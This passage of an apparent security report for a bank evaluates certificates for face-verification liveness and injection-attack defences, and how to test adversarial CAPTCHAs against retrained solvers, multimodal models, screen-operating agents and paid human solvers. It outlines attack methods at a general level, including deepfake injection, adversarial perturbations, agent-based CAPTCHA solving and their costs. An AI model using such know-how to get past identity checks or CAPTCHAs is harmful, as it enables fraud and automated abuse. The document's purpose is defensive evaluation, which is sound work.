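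An example in the standard shows why. Two systems each face ten types of fake. The first catches every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, so it catches 90 per cent overall. The second catches 85 per cent of every type. The first system has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type will get past it every time. ISO/IEC therefore considers it the worse system in a security analysis, unless something else stops attackers from using that type. A supplier's single average could hide a type of fake that always works, so a buyer should ask for the highest APCER of any type.

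Laboratories usually sort fakes into levels by the time, skill and money needed to make them. A printed photo is at the lowest level, and a custom-made mask is at a higher one. The laboratory or the certification scheme defines the levels, so they don't always match across laboratories or schemes.

The number of attempts a laboratory needs grows in proportion to the number of types of fake it tests. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC notes that an artificial finger's age, thickness, moisture and ingredients can all affect the result. A laboratory could easily define tens of thousands of types, and a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Even then, the error rates would not apply to new materials. Fake faces also vary in many ways, so a laboratory has to pick a small selection, and more attempts with those fakes will not show how the system handles a type it left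 out.

ISO/IEC also warns that the tester's knowledge and experience can change the success rate dramatically, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce the result. If 3 per cent of masks get through, this shows that masks can work, but a more practised tester might get 10 per cent through. ISO/IEC therefore suggests assuming that the attacker always uses the best possible fakes, and its standard has a section on refining fakes through repeated testing. A laboratory that follows this advice is doing a limited form of adaptive evaluation.

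ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets a test method and leaves others to decide which error rate is acceptable. A laboratory could follow the standard and report that a product accepted half of the fakes. The bank therefore needs the error rates as well as the statement that a product was "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3". It should also ask whether the laboratory tested the liveness check alone or the full system with the matcher, because a result for one stage may not predict the result for the full system, as the tests by Cao and colleagues showed.

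### Injected video

In November 2024, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for injection attacks. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers fakes shown to the camera (CEN, 2024), so a supplier needs to show results for both kinds of attack.

ISO/IEC is developing CEN's specification into an international standard, numbered 25456, which it still listed as a working draft in June 2026. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts were still discussing a minimum list of injection methods. Allgrove, whose laboratory runs such tests, expects the standard to take almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*.

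ISO/IEC's first draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), describes the evaluation in detail. Its figures may change and may differ from CEN's, but the basic method is the same. Carta's *Injection attack* (2025) explains that an attack counts as identified if it gets past the system once, and as exploited if the laboratory can repeat it. The laboratory then rates how difficult the attack was. Carta edited CEN's specification and runs a laboratory that sells these evaluations.

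The draft distinguishes the injection method, which gets false images into the system, from the images themselves, such as a deepfake video. It has three levels:

| Level | Types of false image | Injection methods | Effort for the whole evaluation | Attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | Developer's own assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days | Up to 19 points |
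| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | All that the laboratory considers practical |

An evaluation begins with a document that describes the product, its defences and the threats it should withstand. The developer may write this document and might be tempted to leave out a weakness, so the laboratory must check that the list of threats is complete. At the two higher levels, the laboratory must also try attacks that are not on the list.

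The laboratory then tests whether it can inject anything, starting with simple images. If it fails within the time allowed, it doesn't have to make the deepfakes. A product can therefore pass because its app blocked the injection methods, without being tested on deepfakes. Blocking injection is a real defence, but the certificate doesn't show whether the product would recognise a deepfake if an attacker found another way to inject video. The number of injection methods is not very informative either. Biometric Update reported that Allgrove described six kinds at a 2026 conference and said that one of them mostly doesn't work against current defences.

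If an attack succeeds and the laboratory can repeat it, the laboratory adds up points for the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it took. It also scores how hard it was to get hold of the product and of the victim's face, and whether a person was watching. It scores each item twice, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it. Here is how two invented attacks on a fully automated check might score under ISO/IEC's draft:

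| | Face swap from public photos | Pixel changes computed from a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | Under 7 days: 3 | Under 25 days: 6 |
| Skill | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 |
| Inside knowledge | Public: 0 | Critical: 6 |
| Access to the product | Easy: 0 | Difficult: 4 |
| Repeating the attack | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 28 |

Both attacks use standard equipment and easily found photos, which add no points. Repeating either takes less than a day (3 points), some skill (2) and some adjustment to the live system (2). A product fooled by the face swap would fail at every level. Most people would consider a stolen model an extreme case, but a product fooled by that attack would still fail at the Substantial level, because the attack scores 28 points, below the threshold of 40.

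A Substantial certificate therefore implies resistance to attacks that the laboratory may never have tried. The draft gives 10 points to an attack that takes more than 25 days to develop, so such an attack could easily total less than 40 points. But the laboratory has 25 person-days for the whole evaluation, including the paperwork and the report. Although it can use tools from earlier evaluations, a determined attacker can still spend longer on one product than the laboratory did.

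A product fails if a single repeatable attack at or below the certified level fools it, however rarely the attack works. But an attack that succeeds once in 50 attempts may never succeed during the test, or may succeed once and then not again. ISO/IEC's draft requires no attack success rate, so a pass can't show that Larkfield's attacker would succeed in at most 2 per cent of campaigns. If an attack rated above the certified level fools the product, the product still passes and the attack becomes "residual risk". The developer may keep the report private, so a buyer might never learn about the attack.

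The draft also requires at least 300 attempts by genuine users and recommends that the product reject no more than 15 per cent of them. That is 45 rejections in 300 attempts, whereas Larkfield's claim allows only 15 rejections. A product could therefore pass the test at a strict setting that the bank would never use.

In October, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reported that a product from the biometrics company Idemia had stopped every injection attack in a test by the laboratory BixeLab. This is a good result, but its value to a bank depends on the test's level, the number and kinds of attack, and whether any deepfake reached the part of the product meant to recognise it.

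### Certificates with a pass mark

ISO/IEC 19989 applies the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of computer products, to biometric systems. The evaluator looks for weaknesses and rates how much effort an attacker would need to exploit each one. The injection draft uses the same approach, and its point bands correspond to Common Criteria levels. This kind of evaluation supports claims about capable attackers better than an average error rate does, because the evaluator can concentrate on whatever looks weakest, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

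The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, launched a certification programme for face verification in 2024 that sets numerical limits. The programme requires at least 10,000 test verifications (Biometric Update, *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*), and accredited laboratories are responsible for the testing (FIDO Alliance, *Face Verification Certification Process Overview*).

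FIDO has both tightened and loosened its limits on accepted fakes. The revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) shows that a 2018 draft required an acceptance rate below 50 per cent for every type of fake and below 20 per cent for most types. FIDO lowered the limit to 7 per cent in 2020, and a year later it introduced two levels, with limits of 15 per cent for Level 1 and 7 per cent for Level 2. These changes came before the face verification programme, but they show that a pass mark is a policy choice.

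FIDO's two levels have different pass marks, while the levels in the injection draft require different amounts of work. Some laboratories also use "Level 2" to mean a more expensive class of fakes.

One certificate on the FIDO Alliance's list shows that a product passed at Level 1 under version 4.0 of the requirements. In the laboratory's tests, the product accepted no impostors, rejected 4.40 per cent of genuine users and accepted 1.76 per cent of presentation attacks. The certificate runs until January 2028 and probably lasts about three years, since its number appears to contain a date in December 2024. Another entry gives version numbers for separate components, including the liveness check and the deepfake detector. Larkfield should be able to compare such version numbers with the software its supplier runs today, because ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software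 could make earlier measurements useless.

FIDO's certificate provides less evidence about injection than it might seem to. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) has a section on injection attacks for face verification, but Haider says the published requirements don't oblige an independent laboratory to carry out such attacks. A buyer should ask whether anyone tried to inject video or only reviewed the supplier's documents. The 1.76 per cent rate covers only fakes shown to a camera.

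Version 5.0 of the requirements will bring FIDO's tests closer to NIST's guidelines. According to Biometric Update, Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics professor who presented the changes in 2026, said that the new version uses more test subjects at Level 2 and lowers the limits for accepting impostors and rejecting genuine users. In August 2026, FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1 as active. Certificates issued under older versions may remain valid for years, so checking a certificate's version number is as important as checking its expiry date.

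| | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | ISO/IEC 19989 | ISO/IEC's injection draft, Substantial level | FIDO face verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Fakes shown to the camera | Mainly fakes shown to the sensor | Images that replace the camera's output | Fakes shown to the camera; injection requirements without compulsory laboratory attacks |
| Attacker's knowledge | Depends on the tester | Part of each attack's difficulty rating | A description of the product and its defences | Depends on the test plan |
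| Effort allowed | No common limit | Depends on the level sought | 25 person-days in total | Depends on the level of the fakes |
| May the tester adapt? | Yes, by refining the fakes | Yes | Yes, and some attacks must be unlisted | Within FIDO's test procedures |
| Pass criterion | None | No practical attack at or below the chosen level | No repeatable attack below 40 points | Limits on accepted fakes and on matching errors |
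| How long the result holds | Small changes may end it | For the version evaluated | Attack ratings can change over time | About three years on one certificate |

None of these schemes appears to require a laboratory to compute adversarial examples, but they don't rule them out. A print or lighting effect designed to fool the model is a fake shown to the camera, so a laboratory could use it under ISO/IEC 30107-3. A selfie with altered pixels fits the injection draft's definition of a modified sample. But the draft's annex lists replayed recordings, edited images, morphs, deepfakes and other synthetic faces as examples, and doesn't mention adversarial examples.

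The laboratory would also need the model or a close substitute to compute an adversarial example directly, and a product description provides neither. A supplier with only these certificates has therefore given Larkfield almost no evidence about white-box attacks. The bank still needs its separate test of the matcher. It should also test what an attacker could learn from the rented version, because none of these certificates covers attempts on that version.

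### Government tests of commercial products

The US Department of Homeland Security has run two series of tests at the Maryland Test Facility. The first ended in 2024, and the second, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested document matching, document checks and liveness checks in separate phases. According to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*, the department wanted to measure performance against realistic and sophisticated attacks and to inform future standards and certification.

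| Phase | Products | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to an identity document | 16 | 10 met all the minimum thresholds; 5 met the stricter goals |
| Detecting fraudulent documents | 7 | 1 met the security target; another met the target for accepting genuine documents |
| Detecting fake faces | 6 active and 12 passive | Results varied widely; the best product accepted no fakes |

Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the matching phase used 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones. False matches are generally more common between people from the same demographic group. A thief with many stolen identity cards would naturally choose one whose photo resembles them, so the average false match rate over random pairs understates the risk from such a thief. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie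 biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some products could not properly crop and extract the portrait from the document, which must happen before the faces can be compared.

The document results were much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that several of the seven products were highly ineffective and none was robust. The test used genuine documents from Maryland and California, so the results may not apply to identity cards from other countries. They should still worry a bank whose evidence is mainly liveness certificates, because a liveness check can't catch a forged card with the criminal's own portrait.

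In the liveness phase, an active check performed best and accepted no fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports large differences between products on the market. The earlier series found that both active and passive checks could be effective but rejected too many genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

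NIST (2023) also tested passive liveness software, running the algorithms on ordinary two-dimensional images without special hardware. This makes the algorithms easy to compare but leaves out the app, the phone's other sensors and any defence against injection.

In September 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the department was extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. The tests will be much more informative if the department first checks that its deepfakes match the intended victim. According to Biometric Update, Schuckers said her laboratory had found that most of the face swaps in existing benchmark datasets did not match the person they were supposed to imitate. A matcher would reject those swaps anyway, so a detector that caught all of them could still miss the ones that would get past the matcher.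 The injection draft avoids this problem by requiring false images that look natural, pass any quality checks and match the victim.

Government tests let a buyer compare products more fairly than separate certificates do, since the same facility tests them all. To keep the comparison fair, the tester has to give each product much the same attacks, which leaves less time to study one product and design an attack for it. A good ranking is therefore evidence that a product handles common fakes better than its competitors, but weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

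### What regulators require

NIST writes its *Digital Identity Guidelines* for US federal agencies, but other organisations can choose to follow them. The guidelines require independent testing of biometric systems, which must accept fewer than 7 per cent of impersonation attacks. FIDO's limit for Level 1 is 15 per cent, so a Level 1 certificate alone does not show that a product meets NIST's limit. The product's measured rate may show that it does, as with the product that accepted 1.76 per cent of attacks.

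Larkfield can't directly compare the 4.40 per cent FIDO rejection rate with NIST's limit. NIST allows a matcher to wrongly reject the same person in 1 in 100 comparisons, but FIDO's rate may also include failed captures and more than one attempt. NIST's limit for document checks is looser, allowing them to accept one in ten fraudulent documents. Most of the products in the Department of Homeland Security's test missed their security target.

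Europe has no single requirement. According to Carta, France's cybersecurity agency has had a certification scheme for remote identity checks since 2021, and the scheme requires penetration tests with presentation attacks, injected video and forged documents. This covers more attack routes than any one of the laboratory standards. The European standards body ETSI also has a specification for remote identity checks, TS 119 461. Carta said in April 2025 that the next revision of TS 119 461 should make tests under CEN's injection specification mandatory. If so, suppliers would need evidence about injection to comply, not just a liveness certificate.

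Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers of high-risk AI systems will have to guard against where appropriate. It is the only one of these rules that mentions the attack by name, but it probably won't apply to Larkfield's face check. The Act's high-risk list includes remote identification systems but excludes those whose sole purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. Comparing an applicant's selfie with the portrait on their card falls under this exception.

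The bank's search for one person applying under several names is harder to classify because it compares one face with many. But the Act's definition of remote identification covers people who are not actively involved, and Larkfield's applicants take their own selfies, so the search may also stay off the list. The bank should ask a lawyer before relying on this. Even a system that had to comply with Article 15 would need a threat model and a pass criterion from elsewhere, because the article does not set a maximum attack success rate.

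### How far a buyer can rely on a certificate

The best argument for certificates is that most buyers can't run these tests themselves. A small bank has no mask makers or injection specialists, and it would be wasteful for fifty banks to each pay a laboratory to run the same test on the same product. An accredited laboratory has a reputation to lose, and it measures how many genuine users the product rejects, which suppliers tend to leave out of their advertising. The Department of Homeland Security's results also show that the minimum standard matters. If some products let through fakes that others catch, a buyer who insists on a test can avoid the worst of them.

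Certificates make products only partly comparable and tests only partly repeatable, although supporters also claim both as benefits. A laboratory can give two products the same fakes on the same day, but ISO/IEC says that error rates are not necessarily comparable across similar tests or reproducible by another laboratory. Larkfield should therefore be cautious about choosing one supplier over another because its certified error rate is 1 per cent rather than 2 per cent, especially if the certificates come from different laboratories.

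The main argument against relying on certificates alone is that an attacker can study a certified product for years after the laboratory has finished testing it. The certificate also covers the product rather than the bank's installation, which has its own threshold, attempt limits and staff. A supplier could hold valid certificates for presentation attacks and for injection even though neither laboratory had tried combining the two, as the Murcia suspect did.

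Certificates can save the bank's testers a lot of work, so critics who call them worthless go too far. Suppose the supplier's liveness certificate covers printed photos, screens and masks, and its injection certificate covers ten kinds of false image on Android but none on iPhone. Larkfield's testers can repeat a few of the certified attacks to check that the current version still stops them, then spend most of their 20 days on iPhone injection, forged cards combined with face swaps, and photos refined on the rented matcher.

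Before they start, the bank should ask the supplier for the full laboratory reports. A good attack to try first would be one that got through in the laboratory but scored too many points to count as a failure.

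## Testing CAPTCHAs against solvers that adapt

The certificates that Larkfield's supplier can send cover faces and documents. The bank also puts a CAPTCHA on the first page of its application form to stop programs from submitting thousands of fake applications a day, which would overwhelm the review staff. Like a claim for the face check, a robustness claim for the CAPTCHA must specify an attacker, a budget and a maximum success rate for the attacker. It must also specify a minimum success rate for people, because a CAPTCHA that blocks a fifth of customers is useless even if it blocks every program.

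### How an adversarial CAPTCHA is made

Most of the work on adversarial CAPTCHAs started with text puzzles, in which the user types a row of distorted characters. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019) called these the most widely deployed kind and expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future. To protect a text puzzle, the designer draws the characters as usual and then computes a change that makes a group of surrogate solvers misread them. With m surrogates, one suitable method is to look for the change d that maximises

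(1/m) Σⱼ E[L(Fⱼ(g(x + d)), y)], with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where Fⱼ is one of the surrogates, y is the correct answer, and L is larger the further the surrogate is from that answer. As in attacks on a randomised face check, E is an average over random versions of the image, which here come from cleaning steps g such as blurring or compression. Averaging over several surrogates makes it less likely that the change exploits a quirk of just one.

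The designer assumes that an unknown solver will make the same mistakes as the surrogates, and that people won't. Text puzzles magnify any effect on either group because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. A solver that reads each of four characters correctly 95 per cent of the time gets the full answer right 81 per cent of the time. If the change lowers its accuracy to 60 per cent per character, it solves only 13 per cent of the puzzles. But if the same change lowers people's accuracy from 97 to 96 per cent per character, their success rate falls from 89 to 85 per cent. One extra misread character in a hundred is hard to detect in a small trial, but it would turn away many customers.

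### What to test it against

The tester should start with solvers that were not used in the design, preferably ones that someone else built and that work differently from the surrogates. For example, if the surrogates read the whole row at once, a held-out solver might separate the characters first.

The tester then cleans the images before solving them, first with ordinary compression and smoothing, then with software trained to remove this kind of change. Cleaning can damage the characters, so the tester should run the same steps on unprotected puzzles. If, after cleaning, a solver reads 30 per cent of the protected puzzles and 35 per cent of the unprotected ones, the cleaning has removed most of the protection, even though 30 per cent looks low.

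Retraining the solver is usually a harder test. An attacker can collect protected puzzles, obtain the right answers, and train a solver on them until the change no longer confuses it. Plotting the solver's success rate against the number of training puzzles is useful because a design that withstands a solver trained on 500 puzzles may fail against one trained on 10,000. The designer can respond with a new change and the attacker can retrain again, so testers have to report whether the designer or the attacker adapted last.

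General multimodal models, which accept pictures and written instructions, need no training on the puzzle. Testers should try them both on their own and as part of computer-using agents, which look at the screen and operate the pointer and keyboard. An agent may fail a sliding puzzle by dragging the piece too far, even when its model correctly identifies where the piece goes. It may also succeed where the model alone fails, for instance by enlarging part of the picture.

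Bot operators can also pay people to solve puzzles as they appear. A CAPTCHA can't be expected to stop these workers, since it is meant to be easy for people. The test should still record how often they succeed, how long they take and what they charge.

Finally, the tester needs a usability trial with the same puzzles, at the same perturbation budget ε, on the phones and computers that customers use. The budget affects both solvers and people, so a designer who tests solvers at a high ε and people at a low one can report two good results that no real puzzle would achieve together.

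### A test on a live platform

Few designers have tested an adversarial CAPTCHA on real attackers. Shi, Ji and colleagues did so with advCAPTCHA, described in *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (2020). They ran it on a large online platform that already estimated how risky each visitor was, and used those estimates to pick out likely attackers and serve them protected text puzzles.

The designers improved the CAPTCHA in stages. They first used a narrow surrogate, then a broader one, which should have made the changes more likely to transfer. After that, they tuned the surrogate on the answers that attackers submitted. When a solver misreads a protected puzzle, the designers can learn something about how the solver works from its wrong answer and adjust the surrogate to make similar mistakes. This reverses the roles in a query attack, because the attacker has to answer the defender's queries to get in.

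The benefit of such a design depends on how many attempts the site allows. As a hypothetical example, if a solver succeeds on 80 per cent of ordinary puzzles and 10 per cent of protected ones, the average number of attempts needed rises from 1.25 to 10, assuming each attempt uses a new puzzle and the results are independent. An attacker allowed three attempts would still get in about 27 per cent of the time.

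A site can also lose genuine users by serving protected puzzles. In the four-character example, where people's success fell from 89 to 85 per cent, about 36,000 more of every million genuine attempts would fail. Serving protected puzzles only to visitors who look suspicious spares most people the added difficulty.

This targeting also makes a live success rate harder to interpret. A platform doesn't know for certain which visitors are bots, so it measures "solver success" as the success rate of visitors its risk system flagged, some of whom are probably people. Suppose flagged visitors solve 10 per cent of the protected puzzles, but people make 5 per cent of those attempts and succeed 85 per cent of the time. The programs' true success rate is then about 6 per cent, so the measured rate understates the protection.

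The opposite error, failing to flag attackers, is more worrying because the risk system would most easily miss those who imitate people well, and they are also likely to have better solvers. The measured success rate would exclude their successes. The test might even count them as genuine users, which would distort the other half of the comparison. The flagged group may also change during a long test. If the more capable attackers learned to avoid the flag, the success rate among the rest would fall even if the puzzles were no harder. A platform could check for these problems by randomly serving protected and ordinary puzzles to flagged visitors during the same week, and by sending known bots through the system to see how many it flags.

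Live results can't show how well the protection survives retraining, because a fall in success doesn't show how many attackers tried to retrain. To test this, the tester needs to retrain a known solver offline and measure its success. If retraining restores most of that success, the protection depends on how quickly the platform notices the recovery and makes another change.

### How far other designs have been tested

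Zhang and colleagues list 16 adversarial CAPTCHA methods in their August 2026 survey. Counted by the survey's three grades, they are:

| Grade | Least demanding | Middle | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the solver during design | 7 white-box | 6 gray-box | 3 black-box |
| What the protection has faced | 5 a fixed solver | 6 routine processing | 5 an informed opponent |
| Where the evidence comes from | 8 the designers' laboratory | 8 outside systems or people | 0 sustained operation |

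Only two methods reach the highest level on both of the first two grades: rCAPTCHA, a text puzzle, and Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, a recent design aimed at multimodal models and agents.

The last zero needs a qualification because the survey's table omits advCAPTCHA, which was deployed on a live platform and so seems closer to sustained operation than anything in the table. The survey includes aCAPTCHA, which Shi, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, but grades it as laboratory work tested against routine processing. Someone who relied on the table could therefore wrongly conclude that nobody has run an adversarial CAPTCHA in practice. The broader finding that such evidence is scarce still seems right.

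The count of five methods with adaptive tests may be too high. Zhang and colleagues describe rCAPTCHA's tests as transfer to solvers it was not designed against, and they mention no attacker who knew about the protection. They give DAC the adaptive grade for withstanding several kinds of defensive preprocessing, but grade zxCAPTCHA as routine although its tests also included preprocessing defences. They gave DeepCAPTCHA the adaptive grade for resisting noise removal, which is only one of the things an informed attacker might try.

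The text design in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) appears to be the best tested in the survey. Its evaluation included simple classifiers, neural networks, general text-recognition software, image cleaning, solvers that adapted, and a study with people. This is fairly close to the full procedure, but it omits multimodal models and paid workers.

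A good grade for outside evidence can also mean less than it seems, because the survey awards it for tests with human users as well as for tests on solvers that the designers don't control. DeepCAPTCHA and Diff-CAPTCHA, for example, have the grade because people took part in their studies. Those studies may show that people can solve the puzzles, but they don't show whether a solver built by somebody else can.

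### What retraining adds

Most of the methods in the survey faced solvers built for a single task. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-Bench*, measured how much a small general model gains from training on particular puzzles. They collected 20 types, with more than 180,000 puzzles for training and 4,000 for testing, and trained a separate add-on for each type on top of one openly available model. The puzzles were not adversarial ones, but the results show what training can do for an attacker. With up to two tries per puzzle, the success rates included:

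| Puzzle type | Model before training | Model after training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted word | 2.0% | 98.5% | 88.5% |
| Letters in sequence | 34.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Telling brightness apart | 22.0% | 66.5% | 96.5% |
| Sliding block | 10.0% | 36.5% | 98.0% |
| Classic characters | 2.5% | 32.5% | 93.0% |
| Arithmetic selection | 1.0% | 2.5% | 95.5% |
| Swapping jigsaw pieces | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

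Before training, the model did almost as badly on the distorted words as on the jigsaws. After training, it solved nearly all of the words and almost none of the jigsaws. A tester who ran only the untrained model could not have told which puzzle would withstand a trained one. On first attempts, the trained model outperformed people on seven of the 20 puzzle types.

The reason some puzzles stayed hard is less clear. Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to visual confusion, interaction and multi-step reasoning. But they fed the model images only 224 pixels on each side, which may have lost detail that a larger input would keep. A better model, or one trained for longer, might also have learned to solve the jigsaw. Low success after one round of training is stronger evidence that a puzzle resists solvers than low success before any training, but it doesn't establish a limit on what solvers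 can learn.

In their tests, the trained model solved the sliding-block CAPTCHA 36 per cent of the time on the first try and 36.5 per cent within five tries. If its tries had been independent, it would have reached 89 per cent within five. People improved from 74 per cent on the first try to 98 per cent with a second. The model therefore seems to repeat the same mistake each time it sees the same puzzle, whereas people correct themselves.

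If a site shows a new puzzle after every failure, a solver that can do only some puzzles gets another chance at one it can do. Repeating the failed puzzle once might separate people from programs better. But an attacker who noticed the repetition could rule out the rejected answer, so the site would have to test repetition against a solver that does this.

### General models without training

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested six multimodal models, one of them in two settings, on 378 puzzles of 18 types. They assumed an attacker who only sends the picture and instructions to a model that anyone can use. The average success rate was 42.3 per cent with the instructions a person would see and 43.4 per cent with clearer ones.

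Success rates varied widely by puzzle type. The models averaged above 40 per cent in both tests on 11 of the 18 types, mostly recognition and simple selection. At 40 per cent, an attacker given three fresh puzzles would get in 78 per cent of the time. Six types stayed below 20 per cent, including clicking icons in a given order, placing a dot at the end of a path, choosing the largest of several regions and adding up the faces of dice.

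The models often seemed to understand these puzzles but could not answer accurately enough. In one dice puzzle, GPT-5 described the rule correctly but got 92 instead of 69, probably because it counted side faces or counted some dice twice. In another puzzle, it described tracing the path to its end but clicked more than 700 pixels away. When it had to click icons in order, it got the order right but missed the icons by 40 to 300 pixels. Wang and colleagues conclude that a puzzle's resistance depends less on whether a model can recognise the objects than on whether it can locate and count them exactly. The models also did badly on 80 puzzles from other sources, failing all 140 attempts at counting holes.

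When GPT-5's prompt included two solved examples, its success rate on rotation puzzles rose from 0 to 50 per cent. On puzzles that required selecting parts of a picture, its success rate fell from 30 per cent to 0 because it described the example picture instead of the one it had to solve. An attacker would include examples for rotation puzzles but not for selection puzzles.

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 memory of its failed attempts within a session, with pass or fail as the only feedback. Across nine hard puzzle types, it succeeded within three attempts in 24.4 per cent of sessions, compared with 21.0 per cent predicted from its ordinary success rate. They take this as evidence that memory does not change which puzzles are hard.

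The test was too small to show that. It had only five sessions per type, and the 24.4 per cent success rate represents 11 successes in 45 sessions. Rotation puzzles and puzzles about relations between objects were each predicted to have no successes but had two in five sessions, so the true rate for each could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The attacker also adapted only by thinking again. It could not retrain the model, break the task into steps or add software for finding objects.

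Those omissions matter because specialised solvers have since reached high success rates. *VIPER Strike* (Qi, He and colleagues) presents a solver for visual reasoning CAPTCHAs, which might ask the user to click the small cube behind the green cone. One part of the solver locates the objects, and a language model then identifies the one the question describes. The solver succeeded on up to 93.2 per cent of puzzles from six commercial providers and did better than people on most of them. Three earlier solvers reached 65.8, 83.2 and 89.5 per cent. The new solver still exceeded 90 per cent when the researchers replaced its language model with one from another company.

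A puzzle that defeats a general model on its own may be easy for the same model with a component that finds objects. The specialised solver in *VIPER Strike* gets its locations from a separate component, so it doesn't depend on the language model, which locates things poorly. Its results make it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' argument that their tests effectively set an upper limit on agents' performance because no tool can help a model that can't work out where to click. The two teams used different puzzles, though, so their percentages aren't comparable.

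Qi and colleagues also propose a defence that varies the wording of the questions without changing the task, and they report that it measurably reduces solvers' success. Sites could reasonably try this, but a solver trained on the new wording may recover, so the defence needs the same retraining test as any other change.

### Puzzles designed for the new solvers

Wang and colleagues used their findings to strengthen a puzzle that the models could already solve. In the original, the user selected the tiles that contained a particular animal. In the new version, the user has to click within 15 pixels of every visible eye of the animal. Some animals appear in profile, so the solver has to check how many eyes are showing instead of assuming two.

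| Model | Original puzzle | New puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | over 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | over 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | over 80% | 20.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as a fall from over 95 per cent to zero. But an attacker can choose the model, so the relevant figure is the highest solve rate, 23.3 per cent. Given three fresh puzzles, that model would get in 55 per cent of the time. The models failed partly because they clicked on an empty cheek where they expected a second eye. Training on a few thousand faces in profile might well correct this mistake, but nobody has reported testing that.

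Wang and colleagues say that the new puzzle remains easy for people, but they offer no user trial to support this. Although pointing at eyes is natural, hitting a 15-pixel target with a thumb on a small phone is less so, and people with unsteady hands or poor eyesight might find it much harder than choosing tiles. The paper recommends that operators check usability before using a strengthened puzzle, and its own proposal needs the same check before anyone can say that it separates people from programs.

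IllusionCAPTCHA relies on visual illusions. Wang and colleagues report that leading models did little better on it than random guessing. How much protection this gives depends on the number of possible answers. With four options, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and an attacker who guesses on three fresh puzzles will solve at least one 58 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that the evaluation used standard commercial models and human users, and they grade IllusionCAPTCHA as tested against a fixed solver. It has therefore not been tested against an attacker who knows about the illusion and prepares for it.

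Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, which require spatial reasoning or attention to several properties of an object at once, were put through a harder test. Their designers tried them on commercial multimodal models and on agents that operate a screen. No other method among the 16 in the survey has evidence from screen-operating agents. The designers also gave the solvers hints suited to each family of puzzles, and an attacker who had studied the design might begin the same way. Hints are a milder form of adaptation than retraining or adding a specialised component like the one in *VIPER Strike*.

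These results will date quickly. The newest model that Wang and colleagues tested came out in November 2025, and none of the success rates above comes from a model released in the second half of 2026. Wang and colleagues warn that capability and cost may change. A site that chose its puzzles because they were hard for models in 2025 should retest them against current models before relying on them.

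### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders of CAPTCHAs often reply to results like these that a puzzle only has to make abuse cost more than it is worth, even if some programs can still solve it. Wang and colleagues make this argument for their strengthened puzzles, which they expect to push attackers from cheap general models to expensive specialised ones. The argument has some force, since an attacker who needs ten attempts instead of one or two spends more and is easier to notice.

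The argument is weak because people will solve the puzzles for very little money. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements that put the price at 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle, with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy on the first try and solving times from a few seconds to tens of seconds. Allowing for failed attempts, a solved puzzle costs roughly 0.6 to 2.5 cents. GPT-5 solved the easy types for less than 10 cents each, and the hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much. A sensible attacker would hire people instead, so making a puzzle harder for programs raises the attacker's costs only until human labour becomes cheaper.

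An adversarial CAPTCHA can't escape this limit, because its changes are meant not to make the puzzle harder for people, and that includes the workers an attacker hires. Attackers can also retrain a solver more cheaply by paying workers to label the training puzzles. Wu and colleagues used about 9,000 training puzzles per type on average, and at the prices above, workers could supply that many answers for under $250.

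A site could try to raise the price of labour by making each puzzle take longer, but genuine users would spend the extra time too. Ten more seconds for each of a million users adds up to almost 2,800 hours. Forwarding a puzzle to a worker takes time, so a tight time limit might catch some forwarded puzzles, but it would also catch people who read slowly or have a bad connection.

Whether the cost of solving CAPTCHAs deters attackers depends on what they gain from each solved puzzle. At 0.6 to 2.5 cents each, a million puzzles cost about $6,000 to $25,000 to solve. That could easily make it not worthwhile to post a million spam comments, or to copy a million pages from a site that requires a puzzle for each one. Against such attacks, a CAPTCHA that forces attackers to hire people is still worth having, provided that it is updated as solving programs improve and does not annoy too many customers.

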